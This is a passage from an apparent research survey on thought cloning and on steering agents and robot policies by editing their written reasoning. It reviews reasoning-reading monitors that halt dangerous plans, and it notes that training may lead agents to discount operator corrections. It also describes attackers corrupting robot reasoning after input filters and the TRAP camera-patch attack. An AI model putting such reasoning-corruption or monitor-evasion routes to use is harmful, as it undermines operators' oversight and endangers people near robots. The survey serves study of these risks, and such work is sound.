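The oracle also did most of the difficult work, because it chose what the agent should do next. Once the agent has the thought "open red door to explore", it only has to walk to the door and open it. In the 213-step demonstration, 23 of the 24 thoughts lasted 13 steps or fewer, so the action generator had to carry out a series of short tasks. It is encouraging that a network trained by imitation did this reliably in unfamiliar mazes, but "near-optimal performance" describes the oracle and the action generator together.

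### How the thoughts helped to find a training fault

The paper's evidence that reading an agent's thoughts helps diagnose failures is an anecdote from the agent's development. An early version did well in training but often failed in tests. Hu and Clune read its thoughts and saw it switching between wrong plans without trying new ones. In one run, it adopted the thought "pickup blue box to complete putnext mission" at step 53 and was still pursuing it when it reached the step limit of 2,880.

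This suggested a cause. They had used teacher forcing throughout training, so the agent had never practised recovering from a wrong thought.

They then tried switching abruptly from correct thoughts at one training step to the agent's own thoughts at the next. The resulting agent wrote nonsense such as "open blue" and "pickup door door". Since they could read this too, they tried gradually lowering the share of correct thoughts during training, which worked. The final agent still has wrong thoughts but can abandon them. In one run, it had a wrong thought at step 53 and had moved on to opening a grey door by step 131.

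That is the order of events in the main text, but the supplement puts the abrupt switch before the insight about teacher forcing, in which case the diagnosis can't have prompted the switch. Either way, the failure of the abrupt switch shows that the diagnosis was incomplete and that timing mattered too. The switch gave the agent plenty of practice with wrong thoughts, so it should have helped if lack of practice had been the whole problem.

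An experienced researcher might have guessed the cause of the fault without reading the agent's thoughts, because good results in training and poor ones in testing are a familiar sign of trouble with teacher forcing. But the thoughts did reveal something that the agent's movements probably would not have. An agent that wanders for 2,800 steps could be lost, unable to work a door, or stuck on a bad plan, and the repeated sentence about the blue box suggests a bad plan. Hu and Clune say the fault would have been much harder to find from actions alone. This is plausible, but they had no comparison group of researchers who saw only the actions, and they give no success rates for the two abandoned versions.

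The repair also changed the training and not the thoughts of a running agent, so the episode supports using thoughts for diagnosis but doesn't test using them for correction. The repair may even have made correction harder. Late in training, the action generator received the agent's own thoughts, some of them wrong, but the loss still rewarded it for choosing the solver's action. When a wrong thought pointed to the blue box and the solver went to the red door, the action generator did better by ignoring the thought and relying on the mission and what it could see. Such training could teach an agent to discount thoughts that don't fit its situation. That would help it recover from its own mistakes, but it might also lead it to discount an operator's correction based on something the agent can't see. The oracle-thought result shows that the final agent still follows thoughts that suit the mission,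 but nobody appears to have tested whether it follows correct thoughts that seem not to fit.

### Declared actions and halted ones

Hu and Clune used the Future Action Declaration Score to measure how well the agent's thoughts predict its actions. The score is how often the agent declared an action in its thoughts before taking it, counting only actions other than movement, such as picking up a ball. It was near perfect, even on tasks much harder than those in training.

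A high score shows that thoughts and actions agree, not that the thoughts cause the actions. Both generators receive the mission and the view, so the agent could write "pickup red ball", pick the ball up and get a perfect score even if the action generator ignored every thought. *UI-TARS* (2025), a paper on a computer-operating agent, describes a similar problem in training data. When an annotator already knows which action comes next, the thought may match it "only by coincidence".

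The score also covers only part of the agent's behaviour. An abridged version of the 213-step demonstration shows just eleven actions other than moving and turning. The score also counts actions the agent takes without declaring them, but not actions it declares and never takes, so when an early agent spent more than 2,800 steps planning to pick up a blue box and never did, its score would not have dropped.

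The oracle-thought test checks whether thoughts affect actions, but only in aggregate. *ReflAct* (2025) tests this for single steps, using the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in a text-based household game. In one example with an open microwave, the model without a thought favoured heating but gave some probability to putting something down or going elsewhere. A relevant thought concentrated the probability on suitable actions, while thoughts with wrong or conflicting information made unsuitable actions more likely.

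*Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks* (2025) tests an agent that rehearses its options in a simulator before a final trial. The experimenters kept the trained agent fixed and changed the reward it received in rehearsal when an angel killed a zombie. The agent became less likely to open the angels' door in the final trial when that reward was zero, and even less likely when it was negative, though it still sometimes opened the door. These thoughts are simulated experiences, so the result doesn't transfer directly to text. But the experiment changes the agent's thoughts and measures the effect on its actions, which a declaration score doesn't do.

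Some uses of an agent's thoughts require only that the thoughts match its actions. In what Hu and Clune call Precrime Intervention, a monitor reads each thought and halts the agent when it detects a dangerous plan. They ran three tests, each forbidding a different act: touching any red item, picking up any ball, and picking up the object the mission asks for. In all three, the intervention prevented almost all the forbidden acts. It required no change to the agent's weights, so an operator could revise the list of forbidden acts after training.

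Precrime Intervention works even if the thought is only a by-product of whatever produces the action, so long as the thought reliably comes first. Its success therefore doesn't show that an operator could have redirected the agent by rewriting its plan. In the third test, the mission pushes the agent towards the forbidden object, and a halt ends the episode before the agent gets there. To test a thought edit, an operator would have to write a different goal into the agent's thoughts and see whether the agent followed the edit or the mission.

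Halting can also stop a harmless agent or leave a mission unfinished, which matters to anyone who wants the work done. The experiment didn't measure how often either happened. Hu and Clune report only the share of episodes with a forbidden act, and a monitor that always stopped the agent at its first step would score perfectly on that measure. Detection was probably also easy in this world, because the agent learned its thoughts from a few fixed sentence patterns.

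### From a solver's thoughts to human speech

Synthetic data let Hu and Clune produce a million demonstrations, generate correct thoughts for mazes of any difficulty, and repeat their experiments in five independent training runs, none of which was possible with human data. The experiments show that an agent can learn to write readable thoughts and act on them, at least when the demonstrator's thoughts are explicit and closely tied to its actions.

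The solver's thoughts met that condition by design, because every step came with a thought translated from the plan that was producing the solver's actions. The thoughts people speak aloud are less complete. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people speaking aloud while they worked out the rules of unfamiliar computer games, which gave 144 successful runs with 136,876 actions. The players didn't voice every change in their thinking, and they sometimes expressed an insight only as an interjection. In half of the runs, players described at least one rule of the game without details such as its timing or exact conditions.

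Random noise in 3% of steps is a poor substitute for these gaps. A network can learn to ignore random thoughts because they are unrelated to the situation, but vague remarks, and wrong beliefs that the speaker acts on for some time, are related to it and therefore much harder to filter out. Hu and Clune acknowledge that their noise does not perfectly simulate online captions, and they warn that an agent could learn false but persuasive rationalisations from people.

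Human data may have one advantage over the solver's. Liu and colleagues found that players voiced 15 wrong conclusions about game rules and later corrected 11 of them. An agent trained on such recordings would see players recover from wrong thoughts, which Hu and Clune's early agent had never practised doing.

Hu and Clune released their code, trained weights and data, but no other group appears to have published a replication on BabyAI. The closest independent comparison is in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), which trained language models to imitate an expert at bandit problems, simple tasks in which a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Models trained only on the expert's actions did about as well as models also trained on its reasoning. Both matched the expert, so thoughts could not have improved the result, and the comparison provides little evidence about harder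 tasks. The paper predicts that thought cloning will do better on those tasks, but cites only Hu and Clune's result as support.

*GTR* (2025) uses thought cloning within reinforcement learning for agents that see images. The corrected thoughts change as the agent learns, and training on them as they arrive can make the agent forget earlier lessons or accumulate errors. *GTR* addresses this by using DAgger to keep all past corrections and sample from them. This is also another way to address the problem Hu and Clune had with teacher forcing, because the agent learns from corrections to thoughts it wrote itself.

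Agents are still rarely trained on thoughts recorded from people. A common substitute is to record a person's actions and have a language model write the thoughts afterwards, as *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025) does with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025), most models predicted online shoppers' actions notably worse when trained without such model-written reasoning. But the paper notes that this reasoning isn't meant to reproduce how people think, and that real think-aloud data would suit that purpose better.

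In *EgoTL*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had 50 volunteers say each step of a household task before doing it. A volunteer might say that she was going to walk straight to an object but will move a chair first because it is in the way. A description written afterwards tends to omit this reasoning and record only that she moved the chair and went on. Models fine-tuned on the spoken thoughts improved at planning and at judging space, but they answered questions and generated video rather than acting.

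The self-driving company Wayve trained its LINGO-1 model, announced in 2023, on commentary that expert drivers gave as they drove. LINGO-1 explains driving actions and answers questions about them. Its successor LINGO-2 also controls the car, according to IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary*. But a model can comment on its driving without using the comments to drive, so this alone doesn't show whether an operator could change the driving by changing the commentary.

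*Game-TARS* (2025), which describes a game-playing agent from ByteDance, comes closest to Hu and Clune's original plan. Players spoke their thoughts aloud in at least three key moments per minute, speech recognition transcribed them, and a language model cleaned up the text. This produced 127 billion tokens of training data from 500 games, about a quarter of the total. The developers found that the thoughts, both human and model-written, were often too abstract to determine the next action. Some players also stopped playing while they talked, so the data paired a lot of reasoning with doing nothing.

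To fix this, the developers had the agent write new thoughts and kept a thought only if the agent then chose the action that the human player had taken. They did this only at steps where the agent had chosen wrongly without a thought. Used at every step, the filter would have the same weakness as the declaration score, because an agent that was going to choose correctly anyway would pass with any thought. Restricting it this way makes it more likely that the kept thoughts influenced the action, although a lucky second attempt could also pass. At these difficult steps, the agent's own thoughts replaced the players'.

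*Game-TARS* reports strong results in games, but its experiments don't separate the effect of the human thoughts from that of the other training data, and none involves editing the agent's thoughts during play. It is therefore still unknown whether an operator could steer an agent trained on human speech as well as the solver steered Hu and Clune's agent.

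## Robot experiments on rewriting a policy's reasoning

Hu and Clune's agent moved around a grid and built its thoughts from a few sentence patterns. A robot arm's policy works from camera images and can miss the object even when given the right plan. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) appear to have been the first to test whether a person can correct a physical robot by changing its written reasoning. They trained a vision-language-action policy with 7 billion parameters to write out its reasoning before moving a robot arm, which they call embodied chain-of-thought.

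### Reasoning from the task down to the gripper

The chain always has the same parts in the same order. The policy restates the task, lists the steps of a plan and picks the step to carry out now. It then writes a short movement command such as "move left", the position of the gripper in the camera image, and the names and positions of the objects. The action comes last. Zawalski and colleagues chose this order so that the reasoning would start from the goal and become more closely tied to the scene, but they didn't compare many alternatives.

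The training recordings contain more than 2.5 million steps, far too many for people to annotate, so Zawalski and colleagues generated the reasoning automatically. One model described each scene and another located the objects in it. A program used the robot's position sensors to work out which way the arm moved over the next four steps, and described the movement with one of 729 stock phrases. Google's Gemini 1.0 then wrote a plan to fit the instruction, the scene description and the movement phrases. The whole process took seven days.

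These labels are explanations written by a model that already knew how the robot had moved, but the trained policy can still come to rely on them. "Move left" roughly summarizes the action the policy has to predict, so it is probably more useful to the policy than a general plan, which may add little to what the image already shows. This may partly explain why edits to this policy work.

Writing out the reasoning improved performance. In 314 trials from two camera angles, the policy succeeded 66% of the time from the familiar angle and 64% from an unfamiliar one. A policy trained on the same robot data without reasoning succeeded 44% and 30% of the time. A version that reasoned only about subtasks, without movements or positions, succeeded 48% of the time from both angles.

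The reasoning also helped explain failures. When the robot reached for a hammer instead of a screwdriver, its reasoning showed that it had labelled the hammer as the screwdriver. An operator may have to change more than the label to correct such reasoning, because the policy writes its movement command before it lists the objects. Zawalski and colleagues caution that the policy could write one plan and carry out another, although they found that its reasoning and actions often agreed.

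### One spoken correction per attempt

For the correction trial, Zawalski and colleagues used the tasks that were hardest for their policy: putting a mushroom in a tall cup, picking up unfamiliar objects, and picking up any object that was not yellow. Without help, the policy succeeded 32% of the time. They then let an operator interrupt each attempt once and say what was wrong, for example "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner" or "release the mushroom now!". ChatGPT rewrote the policy's reasoning chain to fit this feedback. The policy continued from the new chain, which stayed fixed for five steps, and then went back to writing its own.

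Success rose by 48 percentage points, to 80%. Two policies without reasoning, including the 55-billion-parameter RT-2-X, also received one correction per attempt. ChatGPT incorporated the correction into their instruction, but neither policy's success rate rose as much.

This is good evidence that people can correct a robot through its reasoning, but the comparison with the other policies doesn't show that the reasoning was the better place for the correction. Those policies were trained differently from the reasoning policy, and "release the mushroom now!" is a strange instruction for a policy that has learned only to carry out tasks. A fairer test would give the reasoning policy the same feedback through its instruction. The trial also had no control in which the operator interrupted without saying anything useful. Interruption alone probably wouldn't have produced a gain of 48 points,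 but a pause and a fresh start might have freed a stuck robot.

A correction that lasted only five steps was often enough. Those steps may have brought the gripper over the right object, and the policy could then complete the task with its own reasoning. A thought edit can still affect behavior after it ends because it changes the scene from which the policy reasons next.

### Setting the reasoning against the instruction

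The instruction in that trial was correct throughout, so the edited reasoning and the instruction referred to the same object. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested what a robot policy does when the two conflict. They used DeepThinkVLA, a 2.9-billion-parameter policy that looks at the scene, writes a chain of reasoning and produces ten actions, then repeats the cycle. They tested it on ten simulated tabletop tasks from the LIBERO-Goal set, such as turning on a stove, opening a drawer or putting a bowl on a plate.

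To create the disagreement, Trinh and colleagues wrote a program that replaces each object named in a text with another from a list of 29, using the same replacement at every mention. "Turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". The program can alter the instruction or the reasoning, and it changes only the object names. They combined these changes into four conditions and ran 600 episodes of each.

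| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The policy's own, with objects renamed | 76.5% |
| Objects renamed | The policy's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects renamed | Correct reasoning, injected | 59.3% |

The last condition is the thought edit. At each step where the policy would normally reason, the experimenters first ran it on the current image with the correct instruction, saved its reasoning and discarded its actions. They then had it compute new actions from the image, the wrong instruction and the saved reasoning. The correct instruction could therefore influence the robot only through the reasoning text.

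When the policy reasoned from the wrong instruction, its success rate fell from 97.3% to 11.5%, a loss of 85.8 percentage points. Injecting the correct reasoning raised it to 59.3%, recovering 47.8 points, or 56% of the loss. Success improved on all ten tasks, the strongest possible result in the statistical test that Trinh and colleagues had chosen in advance (p = 0.001). The injection would have changed nothing if the reasoning only described what the policy was already going to do.

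The gain varied so much between tasks that the result on one could be a poor guide to another. On "turn on the stove", success rose from 3.3% to 90%, close to the policy's normal 100%. On "put the wine bottle on the rack", it rose from zero to only 10%, far below the normal 91.7%.

Trinh and colleagues were also too optimistic. Before running the last condition, which paired a wrong instruction with correct reasoning, they predicted that it would fall only 5 to 15 points short of normal performance, but it fell 38.0 points short. They had hypothesised that the reasoning, not the instruction, determines which object the policy acts on, so they also expected a wrong instruction to do less harm than wrong reasoning. It did more harm, as wrong reasoning under a correct instruction lowered performance by only 20.8 points. They report this difference only descriptively because ten tasks were too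 few to test it properly. Without the written prediction, a gain of 47.8 points would probably have looked like confirmation of their hypothesis.

Some of the 38 points presumably reflect a bypass, since the policy still receives the wrong instruction directly. But two contradictory texts may also confuse the policy in a way that neither would alone. The injected chains also had their opening and closing markers twice, while the policy's own chains had them once. Trinh and colleagues found that injection changed a single action by up to 0.024, compared with 0.092 for the largest component of the arm's movement. The extra markers don't include an object's name, so they can't explain why the robot went back to the right object, but they may have made the gain larger or smaller.

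The gain of 47.8 points also combines the effects of two changes, because the injection removes wrong reasoning and supplies correct reasoning. Running the policy with a wrong instruction and no reasoning would separate their effects. If that restored much of the lost success, an operator could often delete a bad thought without writing a better one.

Most of the objects on the list weren't in the scene either, and many of the altered instructions made no sense, such as turning on a box of cream cheese. An instruction that the robot could carry out might compete more strongly with the injected reasoning. Operators often need an edit because the robot is doing something feasible that they don't want. Trinh and colleagues didn't test whether the gain was smaller when the instruction was feasible.

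### Where the scene gives the goal away

Trinh and colleagues chose LIBERO-Goal because its ten tasks all start from the same scene, with a stove, a bowl, a wine bottle and a cabinet, so the policy can identify the task only from language. In the other three sets of LIBERO tasks, the scene reveals more about the task. The team had earlier renamed the objects in the policy's reasoning on all four sets, while leaving the instruction correct.

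| Task set | What the policy needs language for | Loss of success |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to do | 19.3 points |
| Spatial | Which of two identical bowls to move | 6.2 points |
| Long | Very little | 4.7 points |
| Object | Which object to put in the basket | 3.2 points |

The loss on LIBERO-Goal was 20.8 points when they repeated the measurement in a rebuilt version of the software. On LIBERO-Long, nearly every scene occurs with only one task. A policy trained there can learn to put the moka pot on the stove whenever it sees a particular kitchen, ignoring both the instruction and its own reasoning. Ordinary imitation learning does little to prevent this.

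The explanation fits the large loss on LIBERO-Goal, but it fits the ranking of the other three sets less well. In the set where the policy puts an object in a basket, it needs language to know which object to pick, yet wrong names did the least damage. Each scene in that set occurs with only one task, so the policy may have learned to recognise the target from the scene. Four sets of tasks are too few to check this well. Trinh and colleagues planned an analysis across all forty tasks but dropped it before computing any result, because their measure of how much the scene reveals barely varied within most of the sets.

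So an operator can't judge how well edits will work on a robot from a test where each scene has one usual task. An edit may fail in that test because the policy already associates the scene with the task, and the same policy may follow edits much better on a table where ten tasks are possible. A real kitchen is probably more like LIBERO-Goal, unless the robot has only ever done one job in it.

### Repair and corruption use the same route

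The policy gained 47.8 points from correct reasoning and lost 20.8 points from wrong reasoning because its actions depend on the reasoning text. An edit can't repair the robot's behaviour without this dependence, which also lets a bad edit spoil that behaviour. Trinh and colleagues conclude that repair and corruption are a single property of the policy. The developer can't keep one and remove the other by changing how strongly the policy follows its reasoning.

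They looked at five episodes in which the policy had the correct instruction to turn on the stove but its reasoning named another object. In three of them, the object was a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was in the scene, and the robot turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, the reasoning named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot went for the cream cheese and failed the task. One of these two reasoning chains ended with "Turn the knob on the cream cheese".

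Five episodes of one task are only suggestive, but if the pattern is general, the average loss of 20.8 points understates the danger, because the program picked replacements at random, mostly from objects that weren't there. An attacker could pick something within the robot's reach. Trinh and colleagues also found that renaming objects did more damage than shuffling the sentences of the reasoning, replacing words at random, or having a language model write plausible but wrong reasoning.

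An attacker with access to the software between the reasoning and action steps could alter the policy's reasoning without touching the robot or changing its instruction. Operators usually defend a robot by filtering instructions, asking for confirmation before it acts on them, or having the model refuse dangerous ones. None of these checks would detect a change made after the policy had written its reasoning. Attackers may not need access to the software. Trinh and colleagues describe earlier work, called TRAP, in which a specially designed patch in the camera image corrupted a robot policy's reasoning.

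TRAP also paired the reasoning for one task with the instruction for another, and found that policies differ in which they follow. GraspVLA completed the task in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and never completed the task in the instruction. An operator could easily correct such a policy by editing its reasoning, but anyone else who could write to the reasoning could steer the policy just as easily. DeepThinkVLA is harder to steer for both operators and outsiders. How closely a developer should make a policy follow its reasoning depends on who can write to the reasoning and how well the developer can protect it.

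### When the robot departs from its plan

These results all concern which object the robot goes for, but a policy can also carry out a correct plan badly. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning policy on ten long simulated tasks and found that it wrote correct plans every time when the tasks matched its training. Most of its failures came from its actions. For example, it might plan to pick up the soup and then grasp the cream cheese. Correcting the plan can't help in such a case because the plan is already right.

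Their remedy, called SEAL, leaves the policy unchanged and checks its actions before the robot carries them out. The policy writes the next step of its plan, then proposes ten different action sequences for that step. A simulator predicts how each sequence would end. The vision-language model GPT-4o compares the predicted final image with the plan, and the robot runs the first sequence that passes.

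Suppose each sequence a policy proposes has probability p of matching its plan, independently of the others, and the checker makes no mistakes. The chance that at least one of ten proposals matches the plan is 1 − (1 − p)^10. If p is 0.2, this is 89%. If p is 0.02, it is only 18%. The check therefore works well if the policy sometimes follows its plan, but badly if it hardly ever does.

The experimental results are consistent with this. On familiar tasks, SEAL raised the success rate to between 94% and 97%. It helped more on new combinations of familiar skills, where going from one proposal to ten added about 15 percentage points. When Wu and colleagues changed the background and the camera angle, SEAL beat the next-best method by more than 17 points. But it succeeded only 45% of the time, presumably because many batches of proposals contained no good one.

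A check like this could help an operator who edits plans. By discarding actions that don't match the written plan, it makes the robot's behaviour depend on that plan even if the plan has little effect on the policy itself. But Wu and colleagues tried it only on plans the policy had written, and it would enforce a corrupted plan as strictly as a correct one. The larger obstacle is the need for an accurate simulator. In the experiments, the simulator was a copy of the robot's simulated world, so its predictions were very accurate. A physical robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital replica, and errors in either could lead the checker to approve the wrong action.

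### Training a policy to mean what it writes

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, tried to close the gap by training policies that drive cars. Their policy describes the scene, explains what the car should do, names a manoeuvre such as yielding or turning right, and outputs a path. They argue that it isn't enough for the path to match the manoeuvre, because the explanation may describe a road that isn't there.

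Foutter and colleagues' definition of a faithful policy is close to what an operator would want from thought edits. If someone changes the named manoeuvre from keeping to the lane to turning right, the car should turn right, whatever the scene shows. Taken literally, this is too strict, because the policy still needs the camera image to plot a path. But the definition describes a test by intervention, a kind of test they consider impractical as a training goal.

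They measured consistency instead. Their critic, a smaller vision-language model called Pinocchio, makes five comparisons:

- the scene description with the camera image
- the explanation with the scene description
- the manoeuvre with the explanation
- the path with the manoeuvre
- the path with the explanation

It learned to judge them from labels written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases. During reinforcement learning, the policy earned reward for a path close to the human driver's and for reasoning that passed Pinocchio's checks.

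On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, a policy rewarded only for its path passed all five checks 43.4% of the time, and its path matched the manoeuvre it had just named 73.6% of the time. Training with Pinocchio raised these figures to 61.4% and 82.5%, though the average error of the path grew slightly, from 4.17 to 4.32. Gemini both judged these results and wrote the labels from which Pinocchio learned, so some of the improvement may reflect a policy that has learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly.

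Foutter and colleagues also used an image editor to add hazards to 66 scenes, such as a fire on the road or a falling cyclist. Some policies mentioned the cyclist in their reasoning but did not adjust their driving. One wrote that it needed to slow down and then sped up. The policy trained with Pinocchio responded properly in both its reasoning and its path in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, a leading open driving model. The paper presents this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about five scenes against three, which is too small to support a strong conclusion. Both policies failed to respond properly in more than 90% of scenes.

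Consistency, like Hu and Clune's declaration score, shows only that the text and the action agree, a limit that Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. Even perfect consistency therefore doesn't establish that an operator's edits will work. A developer who wants a correctable robot also needs to test whether the text affects the action, using an injection like that of Trinh and colleagues.

### Reasoning that disappears after training

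The policy may also write no reasoning, which leaves nothing to edit. Writing a full chain means producing about 350 pieces of text before each action, compared with seven numbers for Zawalski and colleagues' policy without reasoning. The researchers reduced the delay by reusing parts of the chain for several steps, but a robot that has to react quickly has little time to write. Earlier work on hybrid training had found that training robot policies on thoughts could improve their performance even when they wrote none.

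*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), by researchers at Xiaomi Robotics and several universities, took this much further with a dataset of reasoning for nearly 980,000 recorded robot episodes, or about 2,600 hours. The researchers first tested which parts of the reasoning help a policy act. On a difficult simulated benchmark, the policy succeeded 19% of the time without reasoning. Adding only the goal or only the plan lowered success slightly. Adding a movement description raised it by 4.1 percentage points, a predicted path for the gripper by 4.8, and the full chain by 8.2.

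These figures fit the guess that movement phrases made Zawalski and colleagues' policy easier to correct, although they measure performance rather than steering. A statement of the goal helps a policy little if the instruction already gives the same goal. The policy would then be less likely to learn to rely on that statement, and rewriting it might not change what the robot does.

Policies that wrote their reasoning before their actions did not improve reliably with more data. On familiar tasks, pretraining on one collection of recordings raised success by 1 point over no pretraining, but pretraining on that collection and three others lowered it by 3.6 points. The labels came from automatic tools that made mistakes, such as object positions that jumped between nearly identical images. A policy that writes such errors into its reasoning then bases its actions on them.

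The developers' solution, ERVLA, learns from the reasoning but doesn't have to write it. During training, a switch in the input controls whether the model produces reasoning, and it trains in both settings. On the robot, it goes straight from the images and the instruction to an action. It succeeded in 86.9% of trials on a benchmark of altered scenes and instructions, compared with 70.8% for a version trained without any reasoning. On physical robots, it succeeded in 55% of trials, compared with 24% for Zawalski and colleagues' design. The two designs differ in much more than whether they write reasoning at run time, so the gap can't be attributed to the missing text alone.

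This result is awkward for an operator who wants to read and edit the reasoning, because a developer can now remove that text, keep its performance benefits and gain speed. The switch means that ERVLA could still write its reasoning when someone wants to see it. But a model that has practised acting without its thoughts may not depend on them much when it does write them. The experiments on ERVLA measured task success, not its response to edits, so whether it would follow an edited chain is an open question.

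### Getting a policy to accept guidance halfway through a task

If a robot writes no reasoning, its operator has to guide it from outside, usually by giving it a new instruction. In *RoboThink*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that this often fails for a reason unrelated to the instruction's wording. They gave two policies the wrong task in simulation, let each carry out about 30 actions, and then switched to the correct instruction. Fast-WAM completed the new task in 7% of episodes and Cosmos Policy in 20%.

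Both policies had learned all of these tasks from demonstrations, but every demonstration began with the gripper empty and the arm in its usual position. None showed how to put the bowl on the plate with a wine bottle already in the gripper. The new instruction was clear, but the policy received it in a situation it had never seen in training.

Zhang and colleagues fixed this without further training. The robot opens its gripper and runs its past movements backwards until it is near its starting point, and only then receives the new instruction. Success rose to 91% for Fast-WAM and 100% for Cosmos Policy. When the robot had misheard its task, Fast-WAM succeeded in 96% of episodes if it undid its movements as soon as a supervising model rewrote the instruction, but in 56% if it waited until that model reported that it was off task. Running movements backwards cannot undo some effects, such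 as a spilled glass of water.

The same difficulty could affect thought edits, since a rewritten plan also reaches the policy mid-task. Yet in Zawalski and colleagues' experiments, the operator interrupted the robot halfway through a task and it usually recovered. The reasoning chain she corrected included movement commands such as "move left", which make sense from almost any position, whereas "put the bowl on the plate" is meant for a robot that can start the task from the beginning. If a robot is holding the wrong object, its operator may do better to write "release the bottle" into its plan before adding the new goal.

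Zhang and colleagues also tried to correct a robot's movements. They added a small constant error to every movement command, which made the hand drift to one side. Claude Opus 5.5, a vision-language model acting as supervisor, compared the commanded movements with the actual ones and could usually tell the direction of the drift. However, giving the robot corrections in words lowered its success rate. When the drift differed between episodes, Fast-WAM succeeded 42% of the time without advice and 16% when its instruction included advice such as "push right, slightly".

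The policy was reacting to the presence of extra text, not to its content. It changed its movement in the same way whether the advice was to push right or left. Adding a meaningless 38-word note to the instruction when nothing was wrong lowered its success rate from 96% to 51%. An edit can change a robot's behaviour simply because the text looks unfamiliar, so tests of thought edits need a control with added text that contains no correction.

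Zhang and colleagues taught the policy what such advice means by training it on its own planned movements, each corrected for the drift. If the policy plans an action a and the supervisor estimates a drift of δ, the training target is a − δ. With this training alone, the policy could learn the right movement from the situation and ignore the advice, because each situation came with only one piece of advice.

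They therefore paired the same situation with different advice. Suppose the policy plans to move its hand 3 cm to the right. The target becomes 4 cm if the advice describes a 1 cm drift to the left, becomes 2 cm if it describes a 1 cm drift to the right, and stays at 3 cm if there is no advice. The camera image is identical in all three cases, so only a policy that uses the advice can get all three right.

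The contrasting advice made the largest difference of any part of the training. The policy also needed learned markers to separate the advice from the instruction. With the markers but without the contrasting advice, it succeeded in 47% of episodes under a constant drift. Adding the contrasting advice, with no new recordings, raised this to 82%, and with eight times as many recordings it reached 87%. The untrained policy succeeded in 9%. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the advice, the trained policy reversed its correction.

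Success also depended on which part of the policy received the advice. Fast-WAM has one module that predicts how the scene will develop and another that turns this prediction into movement. In an earlier stage of training, the success rate under the constant drift was 2% when both modules received the advice and 22% when only the movement module did. The advice disrupted the prediction module's representation of the scene, which had been fine without it.

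All of these experiments took place in simulation, and the robot stood still for about eight seconds each time the supervising model ran. The advice came from a fixed set of phrases and entered through a separate channel, not through the policy's own reasoning. But the central idea would apply equally to thoughts, since a developer could pair one camera image with several different thoughts and train the policy to take the action that fits each. That should make the policy less likely to ignore its thoughts and act on the image alone, which ordinary imitation training allows.

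A policy trained this way would follow wrong thoughts as readily as right ones. Zhang and colleagues' policy already shows a mild version of this. When there was no drift to correct, it succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 96% for the untrained policy, because the supervising model sometimes reported drift that wasn't there and the policy acted on those reports.

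## Case reports and user studies of people correcting language-model agents

The operator in Zawalski and colleagues' robot trial could see the screwdriver that the robot had missed. A person correcting a language-model agent usually has only text, often thousands of words of it, in which to find the mistake. The ReAct paper by Yao and colleagues contains an early report of someone finding and fixing a mistake this way.

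### One edited run of a household game

The run took place in ALFWorld, a text-based game set in a simulated household. The agent receives a goal, such as examining a piece of paper under a desk lamp, and types commands such as "go to coffeetable 1". A game can have more than 50 locations and take an expert more than 50 steps to finish. Yao and colleagues showed Google's PaLM-540B language model a few human-written examples that mix thoughts with commands, then let it decide when to write a thought.

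In one run, the agent wrote a thought at step 17 that contained a hallucinated sentence, and it went on to fail the task. When a person removed that sentence and added some hints to the thought at step 23, the agent succeeded. Yao and colleagues point out that the person edited a couple of thoughts instead of typing tens of commands.

One run can show that such a correction is possible. The evidence is stronger if this run used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word, as Yao and colleagues did for their ALFWorld agents. An unedited rerun should then have failed in the same way, so the edits caused the success.

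The run doesn't show which edit mattered, because there was no version with only the deletion. The person gave hints six steps later, which suggests that the deletion wasn't enough. She may also have told the agent where to look through those hints, in which case she solved the hard part of the game herself.

The run also doesn't show how often edits work. Yao and colleagues chose the example and don't report how many other runs they tried to correct. If edits fixed one failed run in ten, a researcher who tried ten runs would still have a 65% chance of at least one success. Yao and colleagues left more systematic study to future work.

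### Whether the content of ReAct's thoughts matters

Editing an agent's thoughts can work only if the agent uses their content. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) questioned whether ReAct agents do. They changed the examples a model was given before each ALFWorld game and measured how often it won. They tested the two GPT-3.5 models on 134 games, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on 60.

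| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in ReAct | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 43.3% | 50% |
| Thoughts replaced by a stock phrase | 30% | 41% | 36.6% | 30% |
| Examples of a different kind of task | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0% | 6.6% |

The stock phrase was a common prompting trick with no information about the task. The GPT models did about as well with it, and did better when the thoughts came all at once, so Verma and colleagues conclude that neither the content nor the timing of the thoughts explains ReAct's success. They attribute that success to the similarity between the examples and the task, because performance collapsed when both examples came from a different kind of task.

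The results for Claude 3 Opus don't fit this conclusion well. With the stock phrase, it won 18 of 60 games instead of 34, a drop that would rarely happen by chance. It also did better than any other model with the original examples. GPT-4's improvement, from 14 wins to 22, is small enough that it could be luck.

All four models also did much worse than those in the original paper. Yao and colleagues had reported a 78.4% success rate for GPT-3, an older model, with their best prompt set. GPT-4 may have struggled with the format of the game, and if so, its results are weak evidence about agents for which ReAct worked well. For PaLM-540B, the content of the thoughts did seem to matter. Its best success rate fell from 71% to 53% when its thoughts could cover only the goal and the current subgoal, and to 45% when it wrote no thoughts.

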